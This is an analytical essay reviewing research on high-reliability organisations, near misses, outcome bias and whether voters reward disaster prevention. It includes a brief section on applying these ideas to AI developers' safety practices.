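In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began asking why some organisations that seemed likely to have disasters did not. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues started with the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations.

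Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits in high-reliability organisations. Staff are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to day-to-day operations, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person with the most relevant expertise make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. Preoccupation with failure most directly protects against being misled by a record without accidents. Staff look for small errors, report them and treat them as possible signs of a larger weakness, much as airlines do through reporting systems.

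An organisation that has hardly any accidents can also study other organisations' accidents. When the space shuttle Columbia was lost, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Since 1996, more than 5,000 of its staff had taken a course on the Challenger disaster, and senior NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session. The programme's leaders encouraged dissent, and if nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves.

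Weick suggested praising reliability inside the organisation and telling stories about past errors, so that people learn how their system can fail. Both would make otherwise unseen work somewhat more visible, but visible benefits may not be enough to sustain it. Haavik and colleagues describe a children's intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions. During the change, nurse turnover was low and death rates fell, although one unit's death rate can't establish that the change saved lives. Despite these apparent benefits, the unit's leaders had to keep protecting the arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old way of working.

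### Should safety be defined by what goes right?

Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in the rival school of resilience engineering, called Weick's definition clever but objected that, in practice, nobody can count things that did not happen. He proposed calling safety a dynamic event instead, meaning an activity that goes well. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, researchers have 9,999 successes to learn from for every failure. Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the traditional concern with what goes wrong and "Safety-II" for an approach that also studies what goes right.

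Sutcliffe and Weick see little conflict, because paying attention to failure is part of the constant adjustment that makes things go right. Haavik and colleagues agree that Hollnagel is partly playing with words, but they think researchers in the two schools study different things. High-reliability researchers tend to ask what structure and culture an organisation should have. Resilience engineering researchers look at how people actually do a job, including the departures from procedure that make it possible, and are slower to call those departures errors.

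Hollnagel's definition lets an organisation count successes but not averted harms, since most of the 9,999 successes may have involved no threat at all. NASA's managers were counting successes when they cited 112 flights, and the count reassured them. Hollnagel's advice is more useful as a reason to examine how the work succeeded. For the 1988 shuttle flight, that would have meant asking why the shuttle survived with a missing tile. It survived because there happened to be an aluminium plate under the missing tile.

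### Weaknesses in the evidence

Roberts acknowledges the limits of her field. Researchers usually choose organisations they already regard as reliable, so they can't tell whether less reliable ones have the same habits. The original team studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, and knew little about their history. Authors still disagree about what counts as a high-reliability organisation. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that complex and tightly connected systems will eventually fail, so he could reply that a good record only means the accident hasn't happened yet.

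Roberts tells a story, probably invented, about an army officer who watched a gun crew just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody could explain why. A veteran of the previous war recognised that the soldier was holding the horses, though there were no longer any horses to hold. Some habits of reliable organisations may be equally useless, and a researcher who arrives during a period without accidents could easily mistake them for the reason there were none.

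Accident investigators have the opposite problem, because they start from a failure and know which warning mattered. Before the Columbia accident, foam was one of many risks NASA had accepted, and managers were more worried about the engines and boosters. Rasmussen points out that workers almost never follow rules exactly, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. To learn how dangerous normalised deviance is, researchers would also need to count the organisations that tolerated similar departures and had no accident.

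The Columbia investigators did avoid one such mistake. They concluded that uneven photo coverage probably explained why five of the seven known ramp losses, including the last, had occurred on Columbia, which at first looked like a pattern that NASA should have spotted. NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but from only 14 of the 30 flown by its sister ship Discovery.

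### Applying these ideas to AI developers

Some AI safety researchers want developers to borrow practices from high-reliability organisations. They recommend hiring outsiders to attack models to find weaknesses, appointing a chief risk officer, and having internal auditors report directly to the board of directors. Developers would also have to present evidence that their plans were safe before going ahead, so that worried staff would not have to prove them unsafe, as Columbia's engineers had to. The researchers don't expect these practices to be enough, because nobody understands the inner workings of AI models nearly as well as engineers understand nuclear reactors, for which they have a well-tested theory.

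The same researchers illustrate the danger with a fictional company whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for more capable models. A hacker then tries to attack a bank with one of its models but fails, and the company fixes that particular problem. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive replies that the last warning came to nothing. Terrorists later use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The chief executive reasons as NASA did about foam, but a fictional example can't show whether AI companies think this way.

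In the researchers' picture of a well-run AI industry, notable small failures would be rare, and their rarity would indicate a strong safety culture. Weick's argument is a reason to be careful with that indicator. A company may report few failures because its staff prevent them, because its models are harmless in the relevant respect, or because nobody is looking for them.

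## Experiments on how people judge prevention that worked

The second step of the argument is that people who see no harm infer that the risk was small. Real events are a poor test of this claim, because places that suffered a disaster and places that escaped one usually differ in many other ways. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same danger and preventive measure to everyone and vary only the outcome.

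Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021), in *If it works we didn’t need it*, report three experiments on how people judge prevention that worked, prompted by arguments over COVID-19 restrictions. They had found no earlier research on how ordinary people decide that a measure was an overreaction.

### The dam and the blackouts

Participants read two stories. In one, a dam might fail and flood a town, and the preventive measure was a costly construction project that displaced half the town. In the other, a power company used rolling blackouts during the hottest weeks of the year to avoid destructive wildfires. Participants rated each measure on a scale from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction"). They gave one rating before they knew the outcome and another afterwards, without being reminded of the first.

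All the participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned $1.12 for about seven minutes' work. The researchers asked them factual questions about the stories, such as whether an event had happened, and replaced anyone who answered wrongly.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | People analysed | People excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
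| 1 | The stated risk, the outcome, and whether the story linked the outcome to the measure | 320 | 154 (32%) |
| 2 | The stated risk, the outcome, and whether the measure was meant to prevent the harm or limit it | 321 | 311 (49%) |
| 3 | What participants learned about events with the measure or without it | 481 | 40 (8%) |

The first two experiments excluded many participants. Answers from people who can't remember whether the town flooded reveal little about how people judge floods, but the public includes many such people, so the results describe attentive readers. If one version of a story was harder to remember than another, the exclusions may also have made the groups less comparable.

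Kominsky and colleagues wanted to choose between two theories of how people imagine what might happen. According to one, people give extreme outcomes too much weight, so even a 5% chance that a dam will fail catastrophically should make an expensive repair seem justified. According to the other, people mostly imagine outcomes that are both likely and good, so they should seldom picture the dam failing and should find the repair excessive.

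### Suspicion came before success

The results fit the second theory better. In experiment 2, before anyone knew the outcome, ratings averaged 71.1 when the story described a low risk and 58.4 when it described a high one. In experiment 1, ratings for the dam project averaged 76.2 at low risk and 55.5 at high risk, and those for the blackouts averaged 71.4 and 62.4. All of these averages are above 50, so participants leaned towards calling the measures overreactions even when the danger was high and nothing had happened yet.

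Participants in experiment 2 then learned how the story ended. Ratings averaged 56.9 after a good outcome and 42.0 after a bad one. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that a measure that prevents harm will probably look like an overreaction.

That is correct about the final ratings, but it doesn't mean that success made people suspicious. Participants had suspected an overreaction from the start. They were randomly assigned to read about a good or a bad outcome, so both groups should have started at about 65, midway between 58.4 and 71.1. The average then fell by about 8 points after success, which left some of that suspicion in place, and by about 23 after failure, which removed it.

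Even the 8-point fall may not be a response to success, because people may give slightly lower ratings the second time. In experiment 3, most kinds of new information, both good and bad, lowered the second rating by 3 or 4 points.

The preparedness paradox is usually described as a loss of support, in which people accept a measure while they are afraid and turn against it when nothing happens. Participants in these experiments were never very supportive, so their support could not fall much. The experiments are better evidence that success doesn't persuade people who think a measure is excessive than they are of lost support. Averages for a sceptical group don't show whether people who supported a measure at the outset would turn against it.

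The participants may also have been right. Displacing half a town is a drastic way to protect against a small risk, and Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that the stories had no objectively correct answer. They also didn't vary how drastic the measures were. A less drastic repair might have seemed appropriate from the start, in which case the high ratings were a reaction to the severity of the measures and had little to do with what people could imagine.

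Kominsky and colleagues detected no difference in how people judged a measure meant to prevent the harm and one meant only to limit it. They had expected that people might find a measure easier to justify if some damage was inevitable.

### What changed people's minds

In experiment 1, some participants read an outcome caused directly by the measure, or by the danger overwhelming it, while others read an outcome with an unrelated explanation. When the measure succeeded, an explicit causal link lowered the overreaction ratings in both stories. People will therefore give prevention more credit if they can see how it worked, which can be used in public communication. Even with the link, though, some suspicion of overreaction remained, and ratings for successful measures still averaged above 50.

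This result also counts against the idea that people ignore the reasons for a quiet period. Participants reasonably rated the construction project as less necessary when they read that the town had stayed dry for an unrelated reason.

Experiment 3 tested the counterfactual directly. Everyone read the high-risk stories and gave a first rating. They then learned either what would happen with the measure in place or what would have happened without it, and rated the measure again. The average changes were as follows, with a positive number meaning a move towards "complete overreaction":

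| What participants learned | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen with the measure | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| What would have happened without it | +4.8 | −3.3 |

The measure looked worse only to people who learned that everything would have been fine anyway. They raised their ratings by 4.8 points. Those who learned that disaster would have struck without the measure lowered theirs by 3.3, a change too small to rule out chance. The gap between the two groups was about 8 points, or 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a small to medium effect.

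A sceptic who says "nothing would have happened anyway" may have an easier task than an advocate who says "it would have been a disaster", probably because participants already tended to imagine a good outcome. The 3- or 4-point drift in second ratings complicates the comparison, however. If ratings would have fallen by that much anyway, the sceptic's message had an effect of more than 4.8 points and the advocate's had almost none.

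The researchers also varied how believable the information was. In one version, the cracks in the dam could safely wait. In another, the sea god Poseidon would have stopped the dam from breaking and given everyone free horses. Believability had no detectable effect on participants' ratings. Perhaps imagining any happy ending, even an absurd one, makes a precaution seem less necessary. But this result may also mean that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted to hear, in which case the 4.8 points are weak evidence about how anyone would respond to a real argument.

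### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result is no evidence of whether the decision was sensible. Suppose engineers tell two town councils that their dams each have a 5% chance of failing in the next year, and both councils postpone repairs. One dam holds and the other fails. The councils made the same choice with the same information, so they deserve the same judgment, but people are likely to blame only the council whose dam failed.

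Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people rated managers whose decisions had nearly ended in failure as highly as managers whose decisions had plainly succeeded. They rated managers whose decisions had failed lower, although only luck separated the failures from the near misses.

The 15-point gap between success and failure in Kominsky and colleagues' second experiment looks like outcome bias too, because participants judged the same measures against the same stated risks. But the scale's wording could also explain the gap. Its low end was labelled "didn't do enough", which is true of a construction project if the town floods anyway, so some participants may have been describing the result rather than criticising the decision. A disaster can also be evidence that the danger was greater than anyone had thought, and someone who revises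 their opinion for that reason isn't biased.

Outcome bias alone doesn't predict the preparedness paradox. A town that repairs its dam and stays dry has had a good outcome, and someone who judged purely by results would praise the council for it. People will call the repair a waste only if they also imagine the town staying dry without it. The bias more reliably helps a council that does nothing and whose town stays dry anyway, because that council has the same good outcome and has saved the money.

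### Escapes by luck

Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin ran most of the experiments on near misses, which they define as events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance didn't. For example, a hurricane turns away at the last moment, or a bomb fails to go off. Their main finding is that near misses often make people less careful.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments, students ran a vehicle's daily operations in a computer simulation and earned money based on how well they did. All saw data about past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier options, even though news that things had nearly gone wrong should not have reassured them.

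In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied householders rather than managers. In their first study, people who read about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, whom Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes as experts. In the second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane. The researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found what they call a strong effect of near-miss information.

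The second study is more convincing. Someone deciding whether to buy flood insurance might reasonably take escaping damage in the past as a sign that the house is in a safe spot. That inference is much harder to justify when the researchers state the probability of damage, and people given the same odds should make similar decisions whatever happened last time.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to protect themselves after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for households facing a hurricane, for cruises and for oil rigs. NASA could have interpreted its 1988 shuttle flight, which lost a tile and survived by luck, in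 either way.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley tested how much visible damage matters. In the first of two experiments, people faced a hurricane threat after learning about a harmless near miss, a near miss with obvious bad consequences, or neither. Those who learned about the harmless near miss were the least likely to take protective measures. They had become more optimistic in general, but their willingness to take risks did not differ from that of the other groups.

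Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that near misses change people's sense of danger more than their estimate of how likely the event is. If that is right, people could become less careful, and protection could weaken, without anyone concluding that the risk was small. The second step of the argument would then be partly unnecessary.

But all of these experiments concern luck, whereas the preparedness paradox concerns effort. A family whose house survives because a storm turned north is no safer when the next storm comes, so it would be wrong to cancel its insurance. A family behind a new sea wall is safer, and can reasonably worry less as long as somebody maintains the wall. Its mistake would be to stop paying for the upkeep. Nobody in the near-miss experiments had to make that decision, and it isn't obvious that people who are careless after good luck would also be careless about a protection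 they can see.

Other researchers have obtained less worrying results. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game for points worth a small amount of money. In each of 400 rounds, players chose a house in one of three villages. One village was safe, while disasters could destroy some of the houses in the other two. When a disaster struck neighbouring houses but missed their own, players became slightly more cautious and some moved away. Losing their own house had a much stronger effect.

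This result may be consistent with the hurricane experiments, because players could see the blackened houses next to their own, which makes a near miss look like a disaster that almost happened. In both the game and the hurricane stories, people responded to damage they could see, and a safeguard that works completely leaves no visible damage.

Dillon also describes an older field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, after some South Carolinians had already evacuated. Dow and Cutter examined what people did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. They found no "cry wolf" effect, and the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. This study matches the argument more closely than an imaginary insurance policy does, because it looked at real decisions by people who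 had already taken a precaution they turned out not to need.

### Florida after Hurricane Dorian

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit Florida, and it grew into a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas by phone over five days as the storm approached (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). Dorian never made landfall in Florida. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey.

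The researchers asked people how worried they were about flooding at home, how concerned they were about its consequences, how likely they thought a flood was in any year, and how much they thought repairs would cost. All four measures fell, but only the fall in worry, from an average of 2.6 to 2.4, was statistically significant. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about 1.7% of samples. A strict correction for testing four measures would require a figure below 1.25%, so even this result is fragile.

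People's estimates of the probability of a flood didn't change significantly. This fits Dillon's suggestion that a near miss changes how dangerous something feels rather than how likely people think it is. But de Wolf and colleagues had no survey from before the storm. People worry more when a hurricane is approaching, so the fall in worry may only have been a return to its usual level.

That usual level may have been low. De Wolf and colleagues found that even during the threat, 59% of respondents disagreed that they were worried about the danger of a flood at home, although 65% were worried about damage from Dorian. As in the dam experiments, much of the lack of concern existed before the danger passed. People who had experienced a flood, or whose friends and family thought they ought to prepare, were more worried and gave higher probabilities.

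### A Japanese prophecy that failed

Many people in Japan had heard that a major disaster would strike on 5 July 2025. The prediction came from a manga artist's dream and had no scientific basis. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed 318 adults two days before the date and again five days after it, when no such disaster had happened. In the second survey, they asked the same people to recall what they had thought and done at the time of the first.

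People remembered having been less worried than they had said they were. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the prophecy had averaged 2.18, but people later recalled an average of 1.89. Anxiety had averaged 2.37, but the recalled average was 2.10. People also recalled less stockpiling of food and water, and fewer changes to their plans, than they had reported. To check that answering the first survey hadn't altered the answers to the second, the researchers asked a separate group of 330 people the question about belief only after the date. This group's answers were similar.

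The changes were small, and most participants had never believed the prophecy. Only five had rated their belief at 5 or higher. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. They do cite similar findings from the pandemic, in which people asked a year later underestimated how risky COVID-19 had seemed to them at the start.

In this case, people who decided there had never been any danger were right, and storing bottled water could not have prevented an earthquake. The study is still useful for what it suggests about memory. If people forget how worried they were and what they did about it, they lose the two facts they would need to recognise successful prevention. A survey taken only after a quiet period would then also be a poor guide to how seriously people took the warning.

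Participants who initially believed the prophecy more strongly became slightly more willing to count a disaster further from 5 July as fulfilling it. People who warn about AI could similarly extend the deadline whenever a predicted harm does not occur.

### AI, politics and long quiet periods

None of these researchers asked about AI, and it is hard to guess how their results would apply to it. Everyone knows that dams can break, but nobody has seen a mass-casualty attack planned with an AI model. If people rarely imagine events that are both unlikely and bad, they may find AI safeguards even easier to dismiss than flood defences. But the measures in the experiments heavily burdened ordinary people. A classifier that blocks a few questions about pathogens has no noticeable effect on most users, so they may have no reason to call it an overreaction. Many won't know it exists, whereas every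 participant in the dam experiment had just read a description of the project.

An overreaction rating also doesn't show how a person will act politically. Someone might think a town overdid its repairs and still vote for the mayor, or never think about the matter again. Kominsky and colleagues note that they didn't connect the ratings to any behaviour, and that the events in their stories didn't affect the participants. Evidence about how people act on such opinions has to come from elections.

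The largest gap between the dam experiments and the argument about AI is time. Participants in the dam experiments rated a single event twice, minutes apart. The argument about AI concerns years in which nothing happens while a company or government keeps paying for protection. To test it, researchers could show people a safeguard's running costs over many harmless rounds and ask after each round whether to renew it. The safeguard would be holding back a real threat for some participants but not for others. Researchers could then see whether both groups dropped the safeguard equally fast, and whether a record of blocked attempts led people to keep it longer.

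The village game comes closest to such an experiment, though its players had no safeguard to maintain. Liang and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people who learned about rare losses through repeated choices came to behave as if those losses were less likely than they were. In the game, a house in a risky village had a 0.9% chance of damage in each round, so a player who lived there for 50 rounds had about a 64% chance of never being hit (0.991⁵⁰). In half of the rounds, the risky villages paid about 25% less on average than the safe one, and the screen showed the odds and the damage throughout. Players still chose a risky village 48% of the time.

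## Whether voters reward prevention

The US federal government spends money on preparing for natural disasters, for example by building flood defences (preparedness spending), and on aid to the people affected (relief spending). *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether either kind of spending wins votes for the president's party.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

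Healy and Malhotra collected data on election results, federal spending and disaster damage for more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they counted spending and damage over the previous three years. Their model compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings, so the results don't simply reflect which party each county usually votes for.

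Counties that received more relief gave the president's party more votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, and each additional vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure". The government's spending matched those incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

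Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why preparedness projects won no votes. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won none, even though voters should have found it easier to tell which president to thank. Larger projects, which voters might have been more likely to notice, won none either. Healy and Malhotra also suggested that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. This explanation is the closest to the preparedness paradox, but they had no way to test it.

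The study found that disaster relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, won no votes, even though everybody could see the disasters it followed. Nearly all preparedness spending also benefits whole communities, and only 0.4% of it went to individuals. Voters may therefore ignore flood defences, like debris removal, because the money isn't paid to them directly, rather than because the benefit is invisible. This makes the study weaker evidence for the preparedness paradox than it first appears.

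A disaster can also help a politician in a way that successful prevention can't. In *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025) examined US mayoral elections from 1989 to 2021. Mayors seeking re-election gained more than 6 percentage points if a disaster struck in the same quarter as the vote, but nothing if it struck earlier. One possible reason, developed in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, is that a shock lets voters learn something new about the incumbent. A mayor whose flood wall holds doesn't get that chance to impress them. However, Taheri Hosseinkhani didn't measure prevention, so the study can't show how voters treat mayors who prevent disasters.

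### How one dollar came to be worth fifteen

Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of later damage. They began by comparing the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, allowing for earlier damage and relief. A county that had spent 1% more suffered about 0.105% less damage. They then converted the percentages into dollars:

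| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average damage per election cycle, 1996 to 2004 | $47.0 billion |
| Damage prevented by 1% more preparedness (0.105% of that) | $49.4 million |
| Cost of 1% more preparedness over two cycles | $6.7 million |
| Damage prevented per dollar in one cycle | $7.37 |

The benefits continue in later cycles but are worth less each time. Healy and Malhotra assume that the investments lose 6% of their effectiveness a year and that the money could have earned 4% interest elsewhere. Together, these assumptions reduce the value of the savings by about a third from one four-year cycle to the next. The total is roughly $5.00 + $3.40 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15.

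The margin of error on the 0.105% figure alone is consistent with savings of about $3 to about $27 for each dollar spent. The estimate is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. If the government funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. Even at $3, preparedness would be a good investment, but voters gave presidents no incentive to make it.

### Suspicious voters

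Voters might not reward prevention even if they fully understood its value. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who are certain that officials spend too little on preventing disasters. These voters still re-elect the officials at very high rates, and would punish an official who spent more, because they can't tell what motivates the extra spending. A mayor who wants a bigger flood wall may be trying to protect the town or to give business to a friend who builds walls.

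A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

1. Out of 100 mayors, 90 are honest and 10 profit from construction contracts. Voters see how much a mayor spends but not which kind of mayor they have.
2. Every town needs more flood protection than mayors usually provide. Nine of the honest mayors and five of the dishonest ones are willing to spend more. The dishonest ones are keener because they gain personally.
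3. A mayor who spends more therefore has a 5 in 14 chance of being dishonest, or about 36%. A challenger has only a 10% chance, so voters who care about the next term should choose the challenger.
4. Only 5 of the 86 mayors who keep spending low are dishonest, or about 6%, so voters should re-elect them.
5. Honest mayors foresee this and stop spending more, which makes high spending an even stronger sign of dishonesty. Dishonest mayors who want to keep their jobs then hold back too.

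Every mayor now underspends, and voters gain nothing by replacing one with another. Nobody in the example doubts that the river floods. Prevention can therefore lose votes even when nobody thinks the risk was small, so a lack of electoral support doesn't show what voters believe about the danger.

People seem wary in this way, at least in a laboratory. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023) had participants play a game in which they could contribute money to prevent a disaster. A leader knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. Participants trusted the leader less and contributed less when the leader could benefit from excess contributions.

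### When nobody can tell whether action was necessary

Fishman and Klunover's *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) presents a different model that includes the uncertainty behind the preparedness paradox. If a floodgate stops all the water, people may never know whether there would have been a flood, but if a little harmless water gets past, they can see that the gate was needed.

In their model, a politician who does nothing loses office if disaster strikes. A politician who acts loses office only if voters discover that there was no threat. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and y the probability that voters never find out after the politician acts. Doing nothing then costs the politician the election with probability p, and acting costs it with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). The politician does better by acting when the first probability is larger, which is when:

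p > (1 − y) / (2 − y)

If voters always find out whether the threat was real, the politician acts only when it is more likely than not to be real. If they find out half the time, the politician acts when the threat has more than a one in three chance of being real. If they never find out, the politician acts on even a very unlikely threat, since nobody can show that the money was wasted.

In this model, politicians are more willing to prevent disasters when voters can't learn what would have happened without action, whereas the preparedness paradox suggests that prevention should then be harder to sustain. The difference arises because Fishman and Klunover's voters know that a well-informed politician acts only when the danger looks serious, so they take the decision to act as a sign that it was serious. Voters who dislike action from the start may judge the politician less generously, and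 the model's result might not hold for them. The participants in the dam experiments seem more like these voters, since they suspected an overreaction before anything had happened.

More sophisticated voters get worse decisions in this model. Suppose voters also use a politician's decision to judge whether the politician is competent. Suppose too that incompetent politicians can't tell a serious threat from a minor one and always act. Competent politicians would sometimes hold back, so acting would suggest incompetence, and nobody who wanted re-election would do it. Fishman and Klunover show that competent politicians end up ignoring what they know and either always act or never do.

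### What people say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election results can't show whether people want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and repeated some of the questions with 2,104 people in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also favored prevention.

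The researchers tested whether these opinions were more than polite answers. Before mentioning prevention, they asked participants what came to mind about disaster spending. 30% brought up prevention, and 33% brought up relief. They also warned participants that more spending might mean higher taxes.

Counterarguments only slightly reduced support for either priority. Participants read nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among people who had read both. The corresponding averages for relief were 0.61 and 0.55.

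In another part of the survey, participants said how likely they would be to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. A governor who spent more had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Spending more on prevention still improved the governor's ratings, by 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the governor spent more on prevention and by 1.5 points when the governor spent more on relief.

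Gilens and colleagues then looked at real votes and found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve disaster prevention measures. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention does about as well as other proposals. Some of these votes followed a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. Its supporters cited Katrina in the argument printed on the ballot.

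People seem less enthusiastic when they have to divide a budget. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked Americans how they would split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median participant gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpret this as the public wanting to spend less than half on preparedness, whereas Gilens and colleagues see mass support for it. The second reading seems more reasonable, because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, a ratio that would give preparedness only about $3 million of the $100 million. But people without a firm opinion may simply divide a budget roughly in half, so the 48% shouldn't be treated as a precise preference.

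Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor told people how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief, and how much damage past disasters had done. Gilens and colleagues report that, on average, these people wanted the state to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. That is strong support for prevention, but it also suggests that people ask for more of everything when a survey doesn't make them give something up.

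### Why support doesn't become votes

People may want prevention and still not reward it because they never learn that it took place. Residents whose street stays dry may not know that the government improved the drainage, whereas anyone who receives a relief cheque knows about it. Journalists are also more likely to cover a flood than a maintenance programme. Gilens and colleagues removed this obstacle by telling participants what the imaginary governor had spent. A referendum removes it too, since the measure is printed on the ballot.

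Politicians may be adding to the problem. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and give no credit, which seems to confirm the legislator's belief.

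Some evidence suggests that publicity helps. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in these counties than elsewhere. They call the result only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

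Telling people about the benefits of preparedness also has a small effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These participants gave preparedness about $6 million more of a $100 million budget. The increase is small given the size of the claimed savings, so ignorance of the benefits is unlikely to fully explain weak support for preparedness.

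Even well-informed voters may care about prevention but decide their vote on other things. The imaginary governor had no party and no record on the economy, and participants knew little except the spending decision and whether they had supported the governor before. In the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, federal preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants, never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before a vote, so probably few people chose a president because of it.

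Short is more confident. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, he says officials are wrong if they assume voters won't reward them for prevention. The surveys give officials a reason to talk about prevention more openly. But the evidence of a reward comes from surveys about hypothetical governors, and the best evidence from real elections shows no reward.

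### Support after a quiet period

None of these surveys tests the second step of the argument, in which people see no harm and infer that the risk was small. The researchers asked about disasters in general, and everyone knows that floods and hurricanes still happen somewhere. They didn't ask about a town that paid for flood protection and then had no floods for twenty years. General polls about AI risk have the same limitation. The election results don't test this step either, because they show how people voted but not how dangerous they thought the risk was.

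In surveys by Gilens and colleagues, support for spending more on disaster prevention fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 became less prominent, while support for spending more on relief fell by 3.0 points. Most people still put prevention first. The fall suggests that support depends partly on a recent scare. But the pandemic had killed a great many people, so the surveys don't show how people respond to a harm that was prevented.

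Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had been through a natural disaster were no more willing to fund preparedness than people who hadn't. This held whether the researchers measured exposure by participants' own accounts or by local records of damage and injuries. If experiencing harm doesn't increase support, the absence of harm may not reduce it much either. But they compared different people at one time, so their results don't show how anyone's opinion changes over a long period without disasters.

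In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra infer from this that interest in preparedness fades quickly even after a catastrophe. The two polls asked different questions, which exaggerates the drop, and some residents may have been satisfied that repairs were under way.

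Governments lose interest too. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, President Clinton reorganised FEMA, but preparedness efforts lapsed when no major storm followed. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In both cases, protection seems to have weakened because no disaster occurred for years. But this was largely due to the weather, and Healy and Malhotra give no evidence that officials had come to doubt that hurricanes were a real risk.

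## How the millennium bug, ozone depletion and measles are remembered

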